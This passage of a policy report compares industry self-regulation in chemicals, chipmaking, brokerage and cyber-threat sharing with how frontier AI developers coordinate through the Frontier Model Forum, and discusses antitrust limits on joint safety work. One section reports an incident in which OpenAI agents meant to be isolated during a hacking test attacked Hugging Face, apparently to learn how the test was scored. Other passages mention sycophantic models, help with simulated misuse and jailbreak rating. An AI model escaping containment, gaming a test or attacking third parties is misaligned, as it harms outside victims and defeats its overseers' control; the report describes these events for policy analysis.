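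Later researchers tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They predicted membership from factors that should not directly affect a plant's own emissions, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. They estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, in a period when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. The earlier version of the study, which used fewer plants and a different main measure, found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in some. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies found that members cut pollution faster on average.

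The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

In the raw data, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that more dangerous plants were more likely to join. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimate that members' rate would have been 4.31 without the programme. That is nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants, so the estimate relies heavily on the model. It was also significant only at the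 10% level, a weak standard. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but this lower estimate of the reduction is easier to believe.

Accidents may have fallen when pollution did not because companies had a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents. A company that has an explosion loses equipment and faces lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some explosions just by being more careful. Cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the pollutants, so a company might gain nothing by reducing them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that the results of self-regulation depend on the laws around it.

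The industry later made outside certification compulsory, from 2005. This was the obvious remedy for a programme in which companies marked their own work, but two studies found no clear benefit:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect.
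- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no significant effect.

One reason may be that Responsible Care had come to require little beyond the law. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of it went beyond legal requirements by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988. Certifying that a company follows a code won't reduce emissions much if the code requires little.

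The Responsible Care programme did help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the programme began. But if the public stops blaming every company for one company's accident, the others have less reason to press it to improve. A safety body can therefore protect its members from the consequences of accidents without preventing many accidents.

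### Research on computer chips

Fourteen leading American chipmakers founded Sematech in 1987, when they were losing market share, and the federal government contributed $100 million a year. It was a research consortium, so its members had no safety rules to follow.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about how Sematech affected its members' research spending. Under the *commitment* hypothesis, the consortium obliged members to spend more on research that would benefit the whole industry, so their total research spending should rise. Under the *sharing* hypothesis, it let them stop paying separately for the same research, so their total should fall. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers and estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, which they took as support for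 the sharing hypothesis.

A fall in spending does not prove that duplication fell. Companies might have used public money to replace their own, which could explain up to $100 million of the cut. Some might also have dropped useful research and relied on their partners to do it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a list of the members' projects before and after 1987 and a measure of whether the companies learned as much for less money.

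The estimate is open to doubt. *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the effect small and only marginally significant, and finds several problems with the study's concepts, data and statistics. The government's auditors were more positive in 1992. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, they said Sematech had shown how a consortium could help improve an industry's technological position. Both conclusions could be right, since an industry can improve its technology while spending less on overlapping research.

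Irwin and Klenow also argued that the savings from sharing research don't justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by cooperating can fund the cooperation themselves. The same argument applies to AI developers if they would otherwise build the same safety tools separately. The case for public money is stronger for research that none of them would do alone, such as work on dangers that mostly threaten people outside the companies.

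### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It took its present form in 2007, when two older bodies combined their oversight of brokers. FINRA examines brokers' businesses and punishes misconduct. Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

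Members fund FINRA through fees, some of which depend on their income and how much they trade. Its board includes representatives of both the public and member firms. FINRA (2025) budgeted for operating revenue of $1.46 billion that year. FINRA's 2025 financial report records $222.2 million in income from investments and $150 million in rebates to members.

FINRA tries to keep its budget separate from its punishments. Its 2026 budget assumes that it will collect no fines, and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* states that it has no minimum target for fines and doesn't base staff pay on them. This removes an incentive to punish people to raise money, but a body funded and partly governed by brokers may still be too lenient with them.

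The enforcement figures can support either view:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary actions | 552 | 431 |
| Fines | $59 million | $75 million |
| Fines, restitution and surrendered profits | $87 million | $154 million |
| Average total per action | $158,000 | $357,000 |

The first three rows come from a law firm's count, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). FINRA took fewer actions but imposed much larger penalties on average. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) links the latest fall in cases to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation, although it says actions have been declining for a decade. The number of firms has fallen too. But FINRA oversees more individual brokers than before, with 639,723 at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount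 growth as dual registration dominates* (2026).

Fewer cases could mean either that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard. Membership is compulsory, which gives FINRA its power but leaves researchers with no comparable brokers outside it to study. A better test than counting cases would be for the SEC to inspect a random sample of firms soon after FINRA had examined them, and publish how many serious violations FINRA had missed.

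### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

Companies in banking, energy and other industries run information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which they warn one another about cyberattacks. The American government began encouraging industries to create them in 1998, and the financial sector's centre opened the next year. A warning can let other members block an attack before it reaches them, but the company that sends it has often already suffered the damage and may worry about its reputation or legal liability.

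The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that some ISAC members "consume more than they contribute" but keep all the benefits. This isn't always a problem, because a small hospital may have no security team capable of finding a new attack, and a large one loses little by warning it. The exchange fails only if the organisations with the best information decide they're better off keeping it to themselves.

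*Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* describes a simulation in which free riding made sharing more volatile and less useful at first. Over time, savings and the perceived value of the information could still make the programme succeed. A new exchange may need a few generous contributors to keep it going until then.

Automated Indicator Sharing, run by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, shows how much can depend on such contributors. It passes technical signs of attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, between computers. Like an ISAC, it relies on participants' willingness to share. The Record reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. Participation fell by 56%, so the average participant shared about 84% less in 2022 than in 2020.

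Auditors blamed the fall in sharing on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep organisations that supply data. CISA attributed part of the fall to one federal partner that stopped sharing (FedScoop, *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*). The inspector general of CISA's parent department later found that CISA had not finalised plans for the scheme beyond the expiry of the 2015 law behind it (DHS OIG, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025).

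These figures measure activity, which is a poor guide to benefit. One early warning is more useful than a thousand indicators that every member already knows. To estimate benefit, a centre would have to record how often its warnings reached members before an attack did, and whether the members acted on them. A similar exchange among AI developers could keep these records from the start. It would be fragile if the one or two companies with the most capable models supplied most of its warnings.

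### How AI developers compare

An accident at one AI developer can affect its rivals. After OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia announced rules for frontier AI companies in general, not just OpenAI. But nuclear operators competed with one another much less than AI developers do. Few households could switch electricity companies after Three Mile Island, whereas a business that loses confidence in one AI model can usually find another. A developer may therefore gain customers from a rival's small accident, and it has a clear interest in preventing a rival's accidents only when they would damage the whole industry.

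Developers' willingness to act will probably also vary with who suffers the harm, as it did in the chemical industry. A company suffers much of the harm itself if its model is stolen or its agents damage its own systems, but other people suffer most of it if a model helps somebody build a weapon. An industry body is more likely to succeed with problems that hurt developers themselves, so governments have more reason to set binding rules for problems that mostly hurt others.

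Inspection is feasible, since OpenAI has already agreed to let four outside evaluators work inside the company. INPO's use of experts from other members would be much harder to copy. A nuclear engineer can visit another company's plant without learning much that would help win its customers, but an Anthropic researcher who inspected OpenAI's training runs would learn what a competitor most wants to know. An AI body would need inspectors who don't work for its members, and rules against sharing what they see or joining a rival soon afterwards.

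The case for sanctions is strong but indirect. INPO and FINRA can put serious pressure on members, while Responsible Care relied mostly on persuasion and produced little or no improvement in pollution. But these industries differ in too many other ways to show that sanctions were the deciding factor. AI developers could copy INPO's mandatory meetings of chief executives quite easily. They could not reproduce FINRA's powers by agreement alone, because those powers exist only because brokers who leave FINRA generally can't stay in business. Insurers could raise the cost of ignoring a warning, as they do for nuclear plants, if developers depended on insurance and insurers knew enough to price the risk.

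The *government backstop*, a public regulator that can act when an industry body doesn't, is well developed only in some places. The EU can fine developers that break its rules. In the United States, the federal testing centre has no power over developers, so an industry body that warned it could not expect the response INPO got from the NRC. The FRONTIER Act would change this by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. Davis-Besse is a reason to require the regulator to explain in writing why it has not acted on such a warning.

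Outsiders also need data to judge whether such a body works. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law made plants report their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to the programme. AI developers publish safety reports, but these don't include comparable yearly figures on accidents and near misses. A body for AI developers could collect such figures from its members, but researchers would need the same figures from non-members to find out whether membership made any difference.

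## What do frontier AI developers coordinate now?

Frontier developers coordinate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum supports research, publishes advice on good practice and gives its members a confidential way to warn one another. Its stated aims don't include inspecting or punishing members, so it has much less power over its members than INPO has over nuclear plants or FINRA has over brokers.

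### Members, money and working groups

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six member companies. Its executive director listed the same six when he testified to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum has the US tax status of a business association and does not lobby, according to *Our mission* (Frontier Model Forum).

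Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and each has a representative on the Forum's board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of the American testing centre's budget. At least four of the six board members it lists work on policy or public affairs. They would usually have to persuade someone more senior before their company acted on a warning, unlike the chief executives on INPO's board.

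To join the Frontier Model Forum, a developer must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, must publicly acknowledge their risks, and must have a safety process that can delay a release. It must also support outside evaluation and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years, according to the Forum's *Membership*. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months.

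xAI, Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers are not members. Some of them would probably pass the technical test, since the Chinese models that UK AISI tested were only months behind closed ones at hacking. Several companies whose models could do similar harm are therefore outside the Forum's confidential discussions.

The Forum has working groups on biology, hacking, the security of AI models and company safety frameworks. By the end of July 2026 they had helped produce most of the 18 issue briefs and five technical reports in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. One brief sorts the results of biological tests into those the public can see, those only trusted experts should see, and those a company should keep private. Another describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Members can still set their own thresholds,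 as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest product is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others could discover it. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is open for comment until 21 December 2026 and includes supportive statements from every Forum member except Meta. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, a company that receives a warning about a jailbreak will know how urgently to act without repeating the sender's analysis.

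Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's four founding members and four philanthropic donors have paid for the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran it at first. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

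The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second. The Frontier Model Forum chose the second group from more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but the Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million. Its annual report doesn't explain the difference, which could include running costs or smaller projects. The report describes the fund as a $12 million initiative, so there isn't enough left for another round of the same size.

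Paying for safety tools together reduces free riding. One grant paid for SecureBio's 322-question virology test, probably the one that OpenAI and SecureBio both ran on Astra. SecureBio and Apollo Research, which both tested Astra, also received grants in the second round, so the fund supports evaluators that test its donors' models. Shared funding makes it harder for one unhappy developer to cut off an evaluator's funding, but an evaluator that hopes for more grants still has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

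### The information-sharing agreement

The March 2025 information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum took about a year to prepare. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how members' lawyers and technical experts worked out what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum had already tried briefing members on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users.

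The agreement has four main rules:

1. The information must concern a vulnerability, a threat or a "capability of concern", and must relate to serious risks that are specific to frontier AI.
2. The member that holds the information decides whether to share it.
3. Only other members may receive it.
4. Recipients may use it for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. They can use it to improve safeguards, for example, but not to make a model more capable.

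The Forum also set up legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It tries to bring together the teams that work on each risk, so they receive information they can use.

The three categories are not equally easy to share.

| Category | Example | What the sender might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A way around a model's safeguards | Little, if rivals' models have the same flaw |
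| Threat | Signs that someone is trying to steal a model | Some reputation, if the theft succeeded |
| Capability of concern | A model that can help design a weapon | Secrecy about how advanced its models are |

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that members had "successfully shared the covered information". Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the sharing had also helped members write guidance on biology and hacking requests that could have good or bad purposes, and build datasets for testing how models handle them. The Forum's *Progress Update* gives no example of a member warning others about a dangerous capability.

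The update also leaves out how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, whether one company sent most of them and whether any prevented an attack. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but didn't name one. Outsiders therefore have only the Forum's word that the exchange works. Jailbreaks and weapons-related findings must stay secret, but the Forum could publish yearly totals and typical delays without revealing them. An outside auditor could also check a sample of warnings.

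The Forum plans a trial in which other frontier AI companies can also exchange information, and it wants to set up channels with governments where needed. The US government also plans an AI information-sharing centre, but in February 2026 a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA said there was no timetable for it, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

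### Sharing information about copied models

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They call it *adversarial distillation* when an outsider copies a model this way on a large scale and against its owner's terms of service.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

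The companies have a commercial interest in this, because a cheap copy takes customers from the original. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, although that figure comes from one anonymous person who had seen the findings. There is also a security reason. Meserole told Congress that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the new model openly, anyone can use those capabilities, including criminals.

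Both reasons can be true, but they don't apply to the same copies. A copy that has learned only to write good advertisements threatens its rivals' revenue but not safety. A company can use the same warning to protect its profits and to prevent misuse, so the agreement's limit to "safety and security" purposes may be hard to enforce here.

Rivals can easily agree to this kind of sharing because the suspected culprits are outside the Forum. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models. A copier that one developer blocks can move to another, so each member benefits when the others get better at spotting copiers. Members also don't have to admit their own failures or reveal unreleased models.

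Even so, the companies are unsure how much antitrust law lets them tell one another, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. Copiers can also avoid contact with a developer by buying other people's conversations with its models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop. Lists of suspicious accounts would probably help little, because the conversations may come from ordinary customers.

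### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed so that they would not interfere with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings in August 2025.

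Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 was sometimes *sycophantic*, agreeing with users when it should not have. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed developers' instructions well when users' requests conflicted with them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

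Each company gained a second check that it had not designed. But each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking the two. The models were already on the market, so the results could improve later versions but not delay a release.

The companies called the exercise a pilot, and they do not appear to have published a second round. Anthropic was not one of the outside alignment testers for Astra a year later. Commercial disputes can also hinder this kind of testing. Shortly before the results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A developer can more easily give access to an independent evaluator than to a competitor, especially before release, when testing is most useful but the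 model is also most secret.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
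| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | A company usually tells a public authority | The developer works with those affected and anyone who can help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

The Forum warns that companies will share less if a voluntary warning can trigger a legal duty to report. It argues that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if authorities expect a full analysis of the cause. It also points out that authorities may receive a report without being able to act on it. In Australia, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread.

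The brief's advice on near misses is more questionable. The Forum prefers to handle most of them through voluntary sharing, because an authority that receives too many reports might overlook the serious ones. But members would then decide which near misses to share, and outsiders couldn't check what was shared. The companies that fund the Forum would also have to obey any reporting law, so they benefit from a narrow definition of an incident. Authorities could instead collect short, regular summaries of near misses and require a full report only for serious cases.

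### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated during a test of hacking abilities. In July 2026, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

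Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. The date of the joint disclosure comes from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account of the AI safety movement in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
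| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 21 July | The two companies disclosed OpenAI's role |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings |

Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. As in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened. OpenAI found out nine days after the attack began and told the public one day later.

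The Forum's agreement could have done little to speed this up. Hugging Face is not a member, so it could not send or receive warnings through the channel. The case fits the agreement's third category, which includes hacking and models acting on their own, and other developers had good reason to check their own agents. But even if OpenAI had warned them as soon as it knew, they would have heard only about a day before everyone else.

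During the five weeks between the disclosure and the full reports, OpenAI could have used the channel to tell other members in confidence which safeguards had failed, without publishing instructions that an attacker could follow. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI did.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell California about the break-in, because nobody was hurt. The investigations that followed came from outside the Forum. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may misbehave, wrote a 91-page report. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

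The public learned much more about this incident than about any warning members have exchanged through the Forum, partly because the victim was another company that could detect the attack and speak publicly about it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might not have known there was anything to investigate.

### Agreeing on a response in advance

In their safety frameworks, developers explain what each company will do to prevent harm, but say much less about what several organisations should do together if prevention fails. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues that this "coordination gap" persists because preparation benefits everyone while its costs fall on the organisations that prepare. Companies also like flexibility, and a detailed plan would limit what they could do in a crisis.

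Uncertainty about what others will do makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites climate change experiments in which people had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the danger and would have preferred to cooperate. AI developers likewise disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are and can't tell how their rivals would respond to crossing one.

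Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for them. Each plan would state its triggers, the organisation's response and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then check the plans for gaps, duplicated effort and conflicts. The organisations would practise their plans in regular exercises, and some plans could stay confidential.

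A useful plan for the Hugging Face case might have required every developer to search its own records within 24 hours of a company reporting an intrusion that may involve AI agents, and to tell the victim what it found. With adequate records, OpenAI might have identified its agents by 17 July instead of 20 July. The plan would not have helped during the first five days, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

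Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file impressive plans that they have no intention or ability to carry out. He suggests requiring some of them to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Governments could also reward good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Both ideas need someone to judge whether a trigger has occurred, and companies would have a reason to write vague triggers if money depended on that judgement. Unannounced exercises would be a simpler start, because they would show whether the people named in a plan answer the phone and have the authority to act.

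The Forum could organise a small version of this exchange now, since its members already share confidential information and have agreed on rules for using it. But an exchange among six developers would leave out most of the organisations that their models might harm, including Hugging Face.

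## What may competing developers lawfully agree on?

Competition law generally lets rival developers warn one another about flaws and threats, but an agreement about when to release models or how much to train them carries serious legal risk. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement mostly involves the first, safer kind of cooperation. The riskier kind became the subject of public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together.

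### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effect on the market. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same thing. Plaintiffs find this much harder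 than proving a per se violation, so the approach a court uses often determines the outcome.

Safety is hard to use as a defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition leads to better and safer products. Developers therefore can't simply argue that competition makes AI dangerous, but they can argue that a particular form of cooperation improves competition, for example because a common safety test helps customers compare models.

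The EU equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which comes close to describing an agreed limit on training. The European Commission doesn't need to find a formal agreement. In a discussion of pricing algorithms, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior Commission official's view that concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough.

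Article 101 also has an exemption for agreements that meet four conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies can't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if challenged. Joint safety research could meet all four conditions. A slowdown by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last two, because the companies would have to show that nothing milder would work and that they were still competing.

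In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. The Commission did not object to other parts of the same cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. An agreement among AI developers to hold back a technology that might cause harm would also limit technical development, although the technology the carmakers held back reduced harm.

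### From shared warnings to agreed limits

The table ranks six kinds of cooperation between developers, from least to most legally risky.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities | Low | A technical warning reveals little about prices or business plans |
| Joint safety research | Low to moderate | Members pool their work, but may stop competing to find better methods |
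| Common tests | Low to moderate | Customers can compare models, but a test may favour its authors' products |
| Common release thresholds | Moderate to high | A threshold can delay a rival's model or keep it off the market |
| Agreed release dates | High | Members stop competing to be first |
| Agreed limits on training | High | Members restrict the quality and supply of all their future models |

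The details of an arrangement can change its place on this list. Common tests become riskier if members must show one another the scores of unreleased models. A release threshold is fairly safe if an independent body publishes it and each developer decides alone whether to follow it. It is much riskier if members promise not to release a model that falls short, or vote on whether a competitor's model has passed. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a threshold also influences when its competitors can clear it.

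Agreed dates and training limits come last because a court could treat them as restrictions on output and hold them illegal per se. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Both promises might delay a model by the same number of months, but the first would be much harder to defend.

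Any developer can delay its own model without breaking section 1, which applies only to agreements. It can also let independent evaluators work inside the company without coordinating with rivals, and Holland & Knight note that Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for binding limits. If Congress passed them, companies would have to follow them and would not need an agreement with one another.

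### Existing protection and its gaps

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to protect joint research, and later extended it to joint production and standards. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members also notify the government, anyone who wins a case against them can recover only the actual damage, instead of the usual three times as much. If an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $240 million with this protection and $720 million without it.

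The Act doesn't cover pacing well, because a promise to do less research is hard to present as a joint research venture. Its provisions on standards protect a standards organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so developers that set up a standards body could still face triple damages for what they agreed there.

Companies that share warnings about cyberattacks can rely on a policy statement that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2014. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers details such as an attack's signature, but it does not settle whether developers may discuss their models' capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. It also describes only how the agencies intend to enforce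 the law, so judges in private lawsuits may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection, because it is a law and includes an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The exemption easily covers a stolen password or a piece of malicious code, but it may not cover a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, since that threatens people rather than a computer system.

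That law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. It was due to end in September 2025, and Congress has granted only short extensions. The House of Representatives included an extension through 2035 in its version of the annual defence bill, along with a new definition of AI. MeriTalk reported in November that 35 business associations were urging negotiators to keep the extension. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a July vote to start debate passed 50 to 46 but needed 60 votes. The defence bill was still unfinished at the start of December. If the law lapses, companies will lose the statutory exemption and have to rely on the 2014 statement, though sharing cyber warnings won't become illegal.

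Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. The department issues *business review letters*, which state whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct a company describes, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A letter can address the exact facts of an AI exchange, but customers and states can still sue, and the department can change its position. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins argues that existing options of this kind leave more room for collective safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

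Competitors have had no general federal guidance on collaboration since December 2024, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were still working on it.

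The old guidelines would have given the largest developers limited reassurance anyway. Under their general "safety zone", the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed 25% for joint research, according to aicentral. Leading developers working together could easily exceed either figure, depending on how the agencies defined the market. For AI safety, a list of permitted subjects would be more useful than a market-share limit.

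### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety discussions between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day that his company would welcome federal safety requirements but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" to begin, according to Scripps News.

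The two positions are closer than they sound. Altman was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in AI companies, and the law already allows much of that work. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate on limits to development, which falls at the riskier end of the table. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond permission for certain conversations.

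Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", suggesting that established companies were trying to keep out competitors. His view matters more because he is also a deputy leader of the president's Super Intelligence Force. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Some smaller technology companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

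Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work but promised a meeting to any developer with a concern. His department was also considering new guidance. Two Biden-era officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, said existing laws applied to dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

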